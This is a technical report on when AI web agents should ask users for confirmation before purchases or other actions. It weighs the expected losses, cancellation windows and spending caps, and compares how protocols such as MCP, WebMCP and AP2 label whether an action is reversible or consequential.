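The derivation assumes that the user never rejects a correct action and that an error caught by the prompt causes no further loss. It also assumes that a reversal always works if the user notices the error in time, and that the user is equally likely to notice it whether or not the agent asked. Finally, it assumes that all losses fall on the user and can be measured in money, so it leaves out harm to other people and the user's interest in making the decision themselves.

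Suppose that p = 0.03, m = 0.6, d = 0.8, r = $2 and a = $0.25. An error rate of 3% is close to GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's office tests. Twenty-five cents is about 45 seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour. For a $40 order that the user can cancel or return, the calculation is

0.03 × 0.6 × (0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $40) = 0.018 × $9.60 ≈ $0.17.

| Action | Average loss that a prompt prevents | Cost of the prompt | Better choice |
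|---|---|---|---|
| $40 order, cancellable | $0.17 | $0.25 | Act |
| $400 flight, cancellable | $1.47 | $0.25 | Ask |
| $400 flight, non-refundable | $7.20 | $0.25 | Ask |

The right to cancel cuts the value of a prompt for the flight by about four-fifths, but the agent should still ask. Nearly all of the remaining $1.47 comes from cases where the user doesn't notice the mistake before the cancellation window closes. Free cancellation would lower the figure only to $1.44. Acting unasked is better only if *d* exceeds about 97%.

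The same relationship gives a sensible limit on what the agent may spend per purchase without asking. With an 80% chance of noticing a mistake, the limit is about $61. It rises to about $121 at 90% and about $240 at 95%, so halving the share of missed mistakes roughly doubles the limit.

So a cancellation window helps only if the user reads the notice and recognises the mistake before the window closes. Someone who checks notices once a day has about an 8% chance of reading one within two hours of a purchase made at a random time. A longer window improves that chance but doesn't make the user more likely to recognise a mistake. If the user would overlook one error in ten even after reading the notice, *d* can never exceed 90%, and no window is long enough for the $400 flight.

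*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a comparable term for correction afterwards. It uses the agent's own uncertainty to estimate the chance that the user will reject and correct an action. If the agent is 70% confident in its best guess about what the user wants, the estimated chance of a correction is about 30%. This suits an assistant whose user is looking at the result. It would be unsafe for a booking made overnight, because the estimate doesn't account for whether the user will see the booking in time to cancel it.

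### How sensitive is the answer to the inputs?

No single party knows all six quantities. The website's operator knows the price, the deadline and the fee for reversing. The agent's developer can estimate error rates and how often prompts catch errors. The other factors depend on the user: how soon they read notices and how disruptive they find an interruption.

The cost of a prompt is the easiest one to underestimate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides it into the interruption, the time taken to answer, and a charge for every period in which the task stays unfinished. The 25 cents covers only the first two. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fare will rise by $60 before the user wakes up. Waiting then costs $3 on average, which brings the total cost of a prompt to $3.25. The agent should now book the cancellable flight without asking, because a prompt would prevent only $1.47 of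 loss. It should still ask before booking the non-refundable flight, where a prompt would prevent $7.20 of loss. Reversibility may be most useful when the user is out of reach and delay is expensive.

The rule gives an odd result when people stop reading prompts. If they catch 5% of errors, as the professional testers did late in their sessions in Anthropic's study, a prompt for the cancellable flight prevents only $0.12 of loss, and the agent should book it unasked. Skipping the prompt makes sense because an unread prompt protects nobody, but the expected loss from acting is still $2.45. A developer who finds such a low value of *m* should look for another check, such as a second model, before giving the agent more freedom. Because of approval fatigue, each prompt also costs more than the value of the time it takes.

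The assumption about how often users notice a mistake also matters. A user who has approved the wrong flight may be less likely to read the confirmation email than one who is notified of a booking they weren't asked about. If approval reduced the chance of noticing from 80% to 60%, the advantage of asking about the cancellable flight would shrink from $1.22 to $0.26. This would favour acting without asking more often than the rule does.

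*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead limits how many questions an agent can ask the user, including clarifications, confirmations and suggestions. It measures a greater demand on the user's attention for questions whose answers are likely to be of little value. Under such a limit, an agent could rank its planned actions by how much loss asking would prevent and ask about those at the top. If it could ask only one question about the three purchases in the table, it should ask about the non-refundable flight.

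The published work closest to the illustrative rule is *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a controller that decides how much checking each action needs. The controller multiplies an action's estimated chance of failure by its estimated consequence, then chooses among options such as acting directly, running a further check, trying the action in an isolated copy, or asking a person. Reversibility determines which options are available. For example, the isolated copy is for changes that the software can reverse or rehearse, and human approval is for actions that it can only compensate for or cannot reverse at all.

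They tested this in a simulation with 120,000 actions in each of 20 repetitions. When the software ranked actions only by how likely they were to fail, 14.75% of the simulated tasks contained at least one seriously harmful error. When the ranking also included consequence and reversibility, the figure fell to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. A simpler method, which multiplied the two estimates and gave the riskiest actions the strongest available check, lowered it to 5.82% but led to 45% more requests for human approval. Most of the benefit therefore came from considering how bad a failure would be, while the more detailed weighing mainly reduced approval requests.

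The simulation is less informative about the value of knowing that an action is reversible. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues removed that information, the share of harmful tasks rose to 15.53%, but the same change removed isolated copies and human approval, and losing those could account for much of the increase. They also assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors, far more than people caught in Anthropic's study. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of harmful tasks rose to 21.0%, though ranking by likelihood alone still did worse, at 24.3%.

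### Settings that a user could choose

Few users could estimate *p* or *m*, and they shouldn't have to. LookOut let its users directly set the thresholds for asking and acting, without entering the underlying values. A web agent could similarly offer five settings, which are again an illustration.

| Setting | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Class limit | R2 | The agent asks before anything in R3 or R4 |
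| Spending cap | $60 per action | The agent asks before larger purchases, even refundable ones |
| Minimum window | 24 hours | The agent asks if the user would have less time than this to cancel |
| Notice | Immediate, or a daily digest | Determines how soon the user can spot a mistake |
| Cap on open actions | $200 in total | The agent stops and asks once unreviewed purchases reach this amount |

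With these settings and immediate notices, the agent could order a $45 lamp without asking if the shop takes it back within 30 days. It would have to ask about a $25 museum ticket that the user can cancel only in the first hour. It would also have to ask about $30 of printer ink that the user can cancel "until dispatch", because that window has no stated length. It would not have to ask about the ink if the shop also accepted returns.

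The minimum window and the type of notice have to be chosen together. If the digest arrives at eight every evening and the agent buys something at five past eight with a 24-hour window, the user hears about the purchase five minutes before it becomes final. The software could prevent this by counting the minimum window from the notice instead of the purchase. A user who wants a daily digest and a full day to react would then need a window of nearly 48 hours from the time of purchase.

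A user needs both the class limit and the spending cap. With only the class limit, the agent could buy a $2,000 refundable ticket, and with only the cap, it could send a medical history to an insurer through a free quote form. *L* is hard to quantify for disclosures, so the class limit is the safer control for them. It will sometimes be too strict, and a user might reasonably exempt harmless messages such as thank-you notes.

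Payment systems already have a version of the spending cap. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open protocol for purchases by agents, which the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, is now continuing to standardise. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user approves the conditions in advance by signing an "open mandate", which can include a budget and allowed payment methods, and the agent buys the tickets in the user's absence. A merchant that is unsure it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm.

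The technical rules limit what a mistaken or manipulated agent can do with that permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The agent must not present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, which stops it from approving several purchases on a single permission. The consent screen must not depend on a language model, and ordinary code must check the conditions.

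With AP2, the user consents beforehand to a specific event, number of tickets and price, so the agent can buy even non-refundable concert tickets. The settings in the table cover purchases that the user has described less exactly, and they rely on the chance to cancel afterwards. The two approaches could be combined, because AP2 lets developers define new kinds of conditions if each has a fixed format and a method for checking it. One such condition could be a minimum cancellation window, if the merchant provided the window in machine-readable form at checkout.

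### How small reversible actions add up

Suppose an agent places 30 orders of $40 each, with the same numbers as before. If the errors are unrelated, there is about a 60% chance that at least one order is wrong. Acting unasked still makes sense because it costs $8.64 on average over the 30 orders, compared with $10.96 if the agent asks every time.

The result changes if one mistake affects every order. The agent may have taken the delivery address from an old email, for instance, so that all 30 parcels go to the user's previous flat. Suppose that the chance of this is 3%, and that the user notices either all the wrong orders or none. The average loss from acting unasked is again $8.64, because expected losses add up in the same way whether or not the errors are related. But a single prompt before the first order could now prevent all of them. It would save

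0.03 × 0.6 × (0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $1,200) ≈ $5.18,

at a cost of 25 cents. An agent that checked each order separately would find 30 times in a row that a prompt was not worth it, and could lose the user $1,200. Even two orders are enough to make the prompt worthwhile if they depend on the same address.

A reversibility score does not solve this. Kang and colleagues score a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. This works well for spotting a single irreversible step, which reduces the whole sequence's score to zero. But 30 orders that each score 0.9 also score 0.9 together, although the user would have to pay 30 return fees to undo them.

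Ideally, the agent would treat all the actions that rest on one assumption as a single action. It will often miss the connection, because an agent that doubted the address would have checked it. A cap on the total is cruder but does not require the agent to notice the connection. A $200 cap would stop the agent after five orders.

Thirty notices a day are harder for the user to read carefully than two, and once the chance of noticing falls below about 69%, the agent should ask before placing even a $40 order. Open actions also tie up money. An agent that holds five refundable hotel rooms at $200 each while the user decides between them may use up $1,000 of a card's limit, even if the user pays for only one.

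A purchase should count toward the cap until the user has confirmed it or the refund has arrived. If it stopped counting when its cancellation window closed, an agent whose user was away for two weeks would regain its full allowance just as its mistakes became final.

In one version of the simulation by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, the software had a running budget for expected harm, and once the budget was full, every further action needed an extra check. With the same amount of computation, the share of harmful tasks rose from 7.02% to 11.82%. The full budget led the software to put effort into low-risk steps late in a task, presumably leaving less for riskier ones earlier. A dollar cap is meant to limit the worst case, so this result is not direct evidence against it, but it does suggest that an agent at its cap should not simply ask about whatever comes next. The agent could show the user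 one list of all open purchases, largest first, and resume once the user has gone through it.

A total is also harder to enforce than a limit on each purchase. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft proposal for an internet standard, describes a spending allowance that several programs can share, such as $2,500 that expires after a day. Every program has to reserve money from one common record before it acts, because two agents that each kept their own record of a $200 cap could together spend $400. An action with an unknown outcome counts as spent. When a payment page freezes, the agent can't tell whether the order went through, and if it assumed that the money was still available, it could buy the same thing twice.

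Zhai and colleagues suggest arranging tasks so that the irreversible steps come late, which can reduce the number of prompts. For a weekend trip, an agent could first book a refundable hotel and a cancellable train, both within the user's limits, and leave the non-refundable concert tickets until the end. It would then ask the user only once, before buying the tickets. If the user said no, the agent could cancel the hotel and the train. If it had bought the tickets first and then found no room in the city, the user would have tickets but nowhere to stay.

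## How can a website tell an agent that an action can be undone?

An agent can leave the non-refundable tickets until last only if it knows which ones they are. It could try to work this out from the page, or the site could label the action in a form that software can read. Websites have had one such label since the 1990s, and two newer systems for offering functions to agents have added several more. Most of these labels separate reading from writing, or important actions from minor ones. Their designers repeatedly discussed reversibility, but no label in general use covers reversibility alone.

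### Safe requests and the Google Web Accelerator

Each request a browser sends to a website has a method. GET fetches something, such as a page, and POST submits data for the site to act on, such as an order. HTTP, the standard for these requests, defines GET and a few other methods as "safe", meaning that the user is asking only to read. The site may still record the visit or charge an advertiser for it, but the user did not request those effects and is not responsible for them.

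Because of this distinction, software can send safe requests without asking anyone first. A search engine can follow every link it finds, and a browser can load a page before the user clicks on it. But the site's programmers choose the method for each link and button, and nothing in HTTP prevents a site from deleting a record when it receives a GET request.

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by loading the links on a page in advance. Some sites had built their "delete" buttons as ordinary links, so the accelerator loaded those too. 37signals, a software company, found that customers of its online organiser, Backpack, were losing pages this way. Backpack's "Are you sure?" box did not prevent this because it appeared only when someone clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the link's address without clicking.

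Search engines had followed links for years without doing much damage of this kind, largely because they could not log in to people's accounts. Google's accelerator worked inside the user's logged-in session, as many web agents do today. Google had relied on the HTTP standard and the sites had ignored it, but users were the ones who lost data. The current standard requires site owners to block harmful actions requested with a safe method, partly because software may load links in advance.

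An HTTP request's method is too coarse a label to help an agent decide which purchases to make without asking the user. A site may use POST for a search form, a refundable booking and a bank transfer. It can respond to a DELETE request by moving a file to the trash or by permanently deleting it.

### The four hints in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI systems to call tools, which are named functions that a server offers with a description and defined inputs. Since March 2025, developers have been able to add annotations to a tool, including four yes-or-no labels called hints. The official MCP blog gives an example of what each hint allows a client, the software that calls tools for the user, to do.

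| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the developer leaves it out | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or services | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

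By default, a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

MCP's destructiveHint is the hint closest to undo, but it distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, such as creating or appending. A tool that books a non-refundable hotel room or emails a passport scan to a stranger deletes nothing, so its developer could honestly set destructiveHint to false. Moving a file to the trash could count as destructive even if the owner has 30 days to restore it. An agent that took "destructive" to mean "irreversible" would therefore ask before moving the file but book the room without asking.

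If a payment page freezes and the idempotentHint is true, the agent can repeat the request without the risk of paying twice. Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing in the outside world, but in MCP an idempotent action can have serious effects, such as permanently deleting a particular file, as long as repeating it has no further effect.

In practice, clients rely mostly on readOnlyHint. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, reports that the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code asks before using any tool not marked as read-only. Claude Code uses the same hint to decide which tools it can run at the same time. Many servers provide no annotations, and according to Model Context Protocol, clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Dumbris writes that developers do not annotate their tools because most clients ignore annotations, and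 clients ignore annotations because so few tools have them.

The designers knew from the start that a server could mislabel its tools. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it cannot trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints unless the server is trusted.

### The proposal for a reversibleHint

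In March 2026, discussion 2382 in MCP's public specification repository proposed separating reversibility from destructiveness. According to Dumbris, the proposed reversibleHint would distinguish tools whose effects can be undone, such as one that moves a file to the trash, from tools whose effects are permanent. The discussion also proposed separate hints for tools that access sensitive data and tools that can send data outside the system.

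The discussion was mainly about data theft. An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads private information, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), an article from a maker of software that sits between agents and MCP servers, links all three proposed hints to that combination. But reversibility is not one of those conditions, and reversibleHint would do more to prevent ordinary mistakes than theft.

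The proposal is at an early stage. Changing MCP's specification requires a formal enhancement proposal, and none of the five that Model Context Protocol listed as open in 2026 is called reversibleHint. One of the five covers a broad set of annotations for governance and user experience, so the idea could still enter the specification through it. MCP also has an interest group on tool annotations, but the group can only make recommendations.

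Model Context Protocol suggests five questions for judging any new annotation. They are a good way to see what a reversibility hint would need:

1. *What would a client do differently?* It could act first and notify the user afterwards, which none of the four existing hints was designed to support.
2. *Does the hint need trust to be useful?* It does, because a client that wrongly believes an action is reversible will skip a prompt the user needed.
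3. *Could a private field do the job?* MCP lets developers add their own fields to a tool, so a hotel chain could test a cancellation label with its own agent. Other companies' agents would not recognise the field.
4. *Does it help with combinations of tools?* Only a little. An agent could use it to put the irreversible steps last, but the hint would not show that 30 orders all depend on the same old address.
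5. *Is it a hint or a contract?* Model Context Protocol argues that if a label is valuable only when it is true, developers should enforce it elsewhere, for example in the system that authorises actions.

The last question is the hardest for reversibleHint. A shopper who relies on free cancellation wants the shop to honour it, but a hint does not oblige the shop to do so. A hint could still save some confirmation prompts if it pointed to terms that do bind the shop, such as the conditions of sale.

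### How WebMCP settled on "consequential"

WebMCP applies the idea of labelled tools to web pages. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is drafting it, but it is not a W3C standard. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) reports that WebMCP entered an origin trial in Chrome 149, a test in which websites can sign up to use an unfinished feature with real visitors. According to W3C minutes (2025), by December 2025 the group had open issues on hints for side effects and on permissions for destructive actions.

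Johann Hofmann, a member of the group, later opened issue 176, "Hint for reversible or consequential actions". WebMCP could already mark a tool as read-only, but it had no hint to distinguish between the other tools. Hofmann's argument, similar to Raskin's, was that people like being able to undo things as they explore an interface, and that agents should have the same opportunity.

The minutes of the group's discussion on 14 May 2026, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), show that it had trouble choosing a word. Hofmann thought that "reversible" was the best match and that "destructive" was close. Victor Huang traced "destructive" to the standard list of database operations (create, read, update and delete) and worried that developers would apply "consequential" too loosely. Huang also described consequential actions as a subset of reversible ones. This is wrong as stated, since a bank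 transfer can be consequential without being reversible. If Huang meant a subset of irreversible actions, the 2,000-dollar refundable plane ticket is a counterexample, because buying it is consequential but reversible.

Hofmann offered two examples. Everyone could accept the first, that drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not. The second, creating a calendar invitation that goes to other people, was less clear, though Huang considered it both consequential and destructive. Hofmann suggested a label for actions that other people would notice, a criterion close to the exposure that Waghmare and Sufi count against exact restoration.

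The group also considered borrowing MCP's openWorldHint. Huang thought it would be meaningless on the web, where everything is open to the outside. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla disagreed, giving the example of adding an item to a shopping cart, which changes the site's records but doesn't commit the user to anything or involve anyone else.

Dominic Farolino of Google, one of WebMCP's editors, doubted that any set of hints would fit every case. A site could instead explain the risk in the tool's written description, for instance by warning that a calendar event might involve an important person and be impossible to take back. The agent would decide based on that description.

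Hofmann objected that the label was not meant for the model. A browser that does not fully trust a model may want to hide certain tools from it, and ordinary code can do that reliably with a fixed value but not with a paragraph of text. Smaller developers, without a big technology company's resources, would also find a fixed value easier to use. This is a strong argument for a structured label, since a model may misread a description or, as Summer Yue's agent seems to have done, lose an instruction partway through a job. But a single yes-or-no value leaves out the kind of detail that Farolino wanted to include.

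The meeting ended with an agreement only to identify use cases.

### Why the label is off by default

Two weeks later, on 28 May, the group had a firmer proposal, under which a tool would count as not consequential unless its developer marked it otherwise. According to W3C's minutes, Farolino and Hofmann had discussed use cases and concluded that most tools, perhaps 90%, are neither destructive nor consequential. Huang had looked at how existing MCP tools work and mildly favoured the same default.

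Their main reason was prompt fatigue. If every unlabelled tool counted as consequential, users would face many questions about harmless actions, and Hofmann did not want them to start approving everything. Hofmann acknowledged the drawback that developers may forget to label their tools. The members agreed that they did not yet have the data to confirm that the default would work, and expected the origin trial to provide some.

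VanderSloot again suggested matching MCP's hints. Huang replied that MCP's designers had not put much thought into those hints, which clients used only to prompt the user. When Farolino asked what else the new label would be for, Huang said the label was a hint, not a strict contract, so a future model might be good enough not to need the prompt. The group then resolved to specify a "consequential" hint that defaults to false.

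An unlabelled tool therefore gets opposite treatment in the two systems:

| Question about an unlabelled tool | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Does it only read? | No | No |
| Is it destructive or consequential? | Yes, destructive | No, not consequential |

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent is about to use 100 unlabelled tools that can change something, and 10 of them are consequential. At the 25 cents per prompt used earlier, asking every time costs $25. Never asking is cheaper only if the 10 useful prompts would have prevented less than $2.50 of loss each on average. In the earlier example, a prompt prevented $1.47 of loss for a $400 flight that the user could cancel and $7.20 for one that was non-refundable. So the better default depends on whether the user can reverse the actions whose labels were forgotten, which the label does not indicate.

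The calculation leaves out approval fatigue, which strengthens the case for WebMCP's default. It also assumes that the 90% estimate applies to the tools that agents actually use. An agent booking a holiday will use more consequential tools than one filtering search results.

Another problem with a default of false is that the agent gets the same value whether the developer decided that the tool was harmless or never thought about it. If the label had a third value for "not stated", a cautious agent could ask about the unlabelled tools and trust the ones that a developer had labelled.

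More importantly for undo, the group initially considered both "reversible" and "consequential" and chose "consequential", which doesn't describe whether an action can be undone. That label is reasonable for deciding when an agent should ask the user, but it can't identify purchases the agent could safely make first and report afterwards.

### What Chrome has done with the hint

In guidance last updated on 1 September, Chrome for Developers (2026) tells website developers to set consequentialHint to true for "high-stakes or non-reversible actions", such as booking travel or transferring money. Booking a hotel room with free cancellation would get the same label as booking a non-refundable one, because both are significant actions.

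The guidance says that the label lets the agent or the browser ask the user to confirm, but it does not guarantee that Chrome will ask. In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) published separate advice for people who build agents, which does not mention the hint. It tells them to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly indicates otherwise, and to ask for confirmation "as needed". An agent that followed this advice would be more cautious about unlabelled tools than WebMCP's default suggests, but it would still have to judge which changes need a prompt.

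In the code that describes WebMCP tools to debugging software, Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, lists annotations for read-only tools, untrusted content and forms that submit automatically, but not for consequential tools. Chrome could still handle the consequential hint elsewhere, but there is no public evidence that the hint makes it ask for confirmation.

The group did not return to the hint at its meetings of 11 June, 25 June or 20 August. In August it agreed to add another annotation, for tools meant only for debugging, according to W3C's minutes. So it could in principle still add a reversibility hint.

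### Letting the site recommend when to ask

Another idea is for the site to state directly how much the user should be involved. Issue 198 in the WebMCP repository proposes a humanInTheLoopHint with four possible values:

- *None*: the agent can run the tool on its own, as with a simple lookup.
- *Notify*: the agent can run the tool but should tell the user, as with a temporary change to a display setting.
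- *Review*: the user should see a preview before the agent finishes, as with an email draft.
- *Confirm*: the user should explicitly approve the action, as with sending an email or deleting a file.

If the developer chose nothing, the value would be "confirm", the opposite of the default the group adopted for consequentialHint. The browser could ignore the recommendation or apply a stricter one. The proposal leaves open whether payments and messages to other people should have stricter rules that a site could not relax.

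Of these labels, "notify" comes closest to the policy of acting first and reporting afterwards. But the site would be recommending a policy without giving the facts behind it. A shop doesn't know whether a customer reads notices within minutes or only on Sundays, or whether they are happy to risk $60 or only $10. It also has a commercial reason to prefer "notify" for purchases, because a customer who has to approve an order may decide against it. If the shop instead stated that customers can cancel within 24 hours at no charge, each customer's agent could apply that customer's own settings.

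A site can also involve the user while a tool is running. WebMCP's draft included a function for this called requestUserInteraction. For example, a tool for ordering a product could use it to show the user a checkout form partway through. On 11 June, according to W3C's minutes, the group discussed replacing it with requestUserInput, which would have three modes, and agreed to specify only the "interactive" mode at first. In that mode, the page itself collects the user's answer.

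This lets the site ask the user when the final price and terms are known. But the site decides when to ask, so users would still get unnecessary prompts and miss some they need. In the May discussion, Huang objected that it would force developers into one kind of user experience, possibly after the user had already settled the matter with the agent. VanderSloot pointed out that an abusive site could bombard the user with requests. This approach also does little for someone who is asleep while the agent works.

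Researchers at Microsoft have proposed a more detailed way to describe actions, called Web Verbs. Each action on a site would become a typed function, whose inputs and outputs have fixed formats. The function could also carry conditions that must hold before and after it runs. In a hypothetical example, a booking function could require that, after it runs, a booking exists that the user can cancel until Friday. The site would still have to supply this information and keep it accurate.

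### Should the meaning be in the page itself?

WebKit, the project behind Apple's Safari browser, opposes WebMCP as a whole. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that Mike Wyrzykowski set out the team's reasons in June 2026. He argued that if an agent finds a site's actions hard to use, the page describes them badly, and the site should fix its HTML and ARIA. HTML defines the structure of a page, including its links, buttons and forms. ARIA adds extra descriptions, used mainly by screen readers for blind people. Improving a page's HTML and ARIA would benefit everyone, whereas a separate list of tools would benefit only agents.

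WebKit also doubts that tools would be as reliable as their supporters hope. The agent would still choose a tool by reading its name and description, and WebMCP's own specification states that there is "no guarantee" that a tool's stated intent matches its behaviour. These words come from WebKit's comment, as quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*.

The Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features for W3C, raised a similar question about using richer HTML. Farolino (2026) answered on 6 August in a comment addressed to the TAG, and so only indirectly to WebKit. Farolino pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had settled on MCP for interfaces designed for software. They had even more trouble getting agents to operate interfaces made for people, and had shown interest in WebMCP. Apple's own assistant controls Mac apps through a separate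 list of actions, even though those apps are known to be accessible. Farolino also cited independent developers who found that WebMCP used three to eight times fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and ran four to five times faster than an agent clicking through pages.

The strongest evidence of demand comes from the origin trial. Sites can offer WebMCP tools by writing JavaScript functions or by adding descriptions to HTML forms. In the comment in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Farolino reports about 172 million registrations of JavaScript tools and about 20,000 of HTML tools. A few large platforms could account for much of the difference, since one platform can offer the same tools on many shop pages. Yoav Weiss, who works on WebMCP for Shopify storefronts, gave a practical reason for preferring functions. Shops want tools for searching the catalogue, managing orders,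 looking up store policies and much else, and nobody could define HTML for all of them in advance.

These arguments are mostly about how an agent should operate a site, and they have less force on how a site should publish its terms. Speed and token counts do not settle where a cancellation deadline belongs. People booking a room, including those using screen readers, want to know the deadline whether or not an agent is involved. If the site put the deadline only in a tool's label, the label could differ from the text on the page, and the user would have no easy way to notice. WebKit's objection is most persuasive here. But HTML and ARIA have no standard way to mark a button as reversible either, so someone would have to design one.

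In an interim comment on 26 October, the TAG recognised that WebMCP addresses problems with slow and unreliable agents, but listed several concerns. One was that WebMCP could create an agent-only description of a page that people and screen readers might be unable to reach. Some members wanted the HTML version fully worked out before browsers release the JavaScript one. The TAG had not reached a final position and was waiting for an updated view from Mozilla. According to Farolino, Mozilla supports the JavaScript approach but wants changes to it.

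### Two hotel rooms with the same labels

A traveller's agent is comparing two hotel rooms, one with free cancellation until 6 p.m. on Friday and one that is non-refundable. If the hotel labels its booking function honestly and sensibly, the agent will probably see the following.

| Label | Room with free cancellation | Non-refundable room |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP method | POST | POST |
| MCP readOnlyHint | False | False |
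| MCP destructiveHint | False | False |
| WebMCP consequentialHint | True | True |
| humanInTheLoopHint (proposed) | Confirm | Confirm |
| reversibleHint (proposed) | True | False |

Only reversibleHint distinguishes the two rooms, and only if the hotel has a different tool for each. Most hotels would presumably offer one booking tool and let the agent specify the room and rate. The tool's label has a single value, so a careful developer would have to mark it as irreversible to cover the non-refundable rate, and the agent would then ask the user about both rooms.

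A site could get round this by changing its tools as circumstances change. On 25 June the WebMCP group discussed a music app whose tool for removing songs makes sense only when there are songs in the queue. According to W3C's minutes, Farolino pointed out that a page can already withdraw a tool and register it again in a new form. A shop could similarly withdraw its "cancel order" tool when the parcel leaves the warehouse. But an agent deciding whether to buy needs to know how long that tool will be available. MCP's interest group plans to consider whether clients should evaluate some annotations while a tool is in use, and whether a tool's response should carry its own annotations. A response could then describe the rate the agent has selected, provided it arrives before the agent books.

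A label that correctly marked the first room as reversible would still omit the cancellation deadline. A user who requires 24 hours to cancel would want the agent to book without asking on Wednesday but to ask first on Friday morning. The agent would also need the hotel's time zone, because 6 p.m. in Tokyo is 9 a.m. in London in winter.

The label would not include the cost of a reversal either. "Reversible" could mean a full refund, a refund less $30, or a credit that the guest must spend at the same hotel within a year. Without the amount, the agent cannot check that the cost is within the user's limits or weigh it against the inconvenience of prompting the user.

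The agent would also have to find the action that reverses the booking. If the hotel offers tools called "cancel_reservation", "modify_stay" and "release_room", the agent could guess from their names, but a wrong guess might cancel one night of the stay or the whole group's booking. A list of inverse actions, like the one Kang and colleagues use, would remove the need to guess. The hotel is best placed to provide this list for its own site, along with the details the cancelling tool needs, such as a booking number.

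Finally, the label would not show what stays changed after a cancellation. The hotel would keep the guest's details, and the bank might take several days to release the money it had set aside. If the traveller had only enough credit for one room, the agent could cancel the first booking on time and at no charge, but still be unable to pay for another that night.

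## What would a website have to declare and build?

A site would need only a few lines to publish the deadline, the fee and the other details missing from today's labels, but keeping its promise to let users cancel takes more work. For example, a shop that offers free cancellation until Tuesday evening has to stop its warehouse from sending the parcel on Monday night.

### One order, from purchase to cancellation

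The declaration below is an illustration, and no existing standard defines it. A shop sells a lamp for $58. The customer has a discount code worth $10 that works only once, and delivery costs $6, so she would pay $54. Her agent asks the shop for a final price at 15:00 UTC on Monday 1 March 2027, and the shop sends these terms with it:

| Part of the declaration | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | place_order |
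| Inverse action | cancel_order, which needs the order number |
| Deadline | Tuesday 2 March 2027, 18:00 UTC |
| Fee before the deadline | None |
| Restored | The $54 and the discount code |
| Not restored | The customer's claim on that lamp, which may sell out; the shop also keeps her name and address |
| Notified | The customer, by email, and the shop's payment company |
| After the deadline | Return within 30 days of delivery; the customer pays $7 postage and does not get the $6 delivery charge back |

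Before buying anything, the agent compares these terms with the customer's settings, which allow purchases of up to $60 if she has at least 24 hours to cancel. She also lets the agent give any shop her name and address. The lamp is within her limit and she would have 27 hours to cancel, so the agent can buy it without asking her.

When the agent calls place_order, it also sends the reference number of the terms it received and an idempotency key, a random string that identifies this purchase. If the shop has since changed its terms, it rejects the order and sends the new ones. When the shop accepts the order, it returns a receipt with the order number, the agreed terms, the address of the order page and the status "held until 2 March, 18:00 UTC".

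The agent immediately notifies the customer and gives the deadline in her time zone. The shop also emails her, so she would learn of the order even if the agent failed to report it or described the lamp wrongly.

At 09:00 UTC on Tuesday she notices that the lamp is black, but she wanted a white one. The agent calls cancel_order with the order number and a new key. The shop removes the order from its queue, reactivates the discount code and replies that the cancellation is complete and the refund is pending. The agent should tell her exactly that, because the money has not arrived yet.

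If she notices the mistake at 19:00 UTC, the same call fails. The shop replies that the deadline has passed and sends the terms for a return. She would get back only $41 of her $54 and have to post the parcel herself, so the agent should ask her before starting a return.

A request the agent sends two seconds before the deadline may reach the shop after it, so the declaration also needs to specify whose clock counts. The simplest rule is to use the time the shop receives the request, and a careful agent would treat the window as closing a few minutes early.

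### Holding the order or reversing it

The shop can keep its promise by accepting the order at once but passing it to the warehouse only after the deadline, much as Gmail delays outgoing email. It could also reserve the $54 on the customer's card without collecting it, so that a cancellation would need no refund.

A delay is easy to build, but customers notice it. Few people mind if an email leaves a few seconds late, but a 27-hour hold rules out next-day delivery. The shop could offer two options, each with its own declaration: dispatch today with one hour to cancel, or dispatch on Tuesday evening with 27 hours to cancel. An agent working while its user slept could then choose the slower option.

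The shop could instead process the order immediately and reverse each step if the customer cancels. Someone may then have to find the parcel and put the lamp back on the shelf. The software also needs information that may be lost when the order is placed. If the checkout only marks the discount code as used, cancel_order won't have a record of which code to reactivate. The customer would get her $54 back, but without the discount she would pay $10 more for the white lamp.

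Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, a paper from June, solve this problem by saving what the inverse will need before they act. Their system lets several AI agents work on the same files or computers at once. Sometimes it must undo one agent's change and apply it again later, so that the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. Each of its tools has three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the inverse will need.
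2. *Exec* carries out the action.
3. *Reverse* restores the earlier state, and the system can run it at any time.

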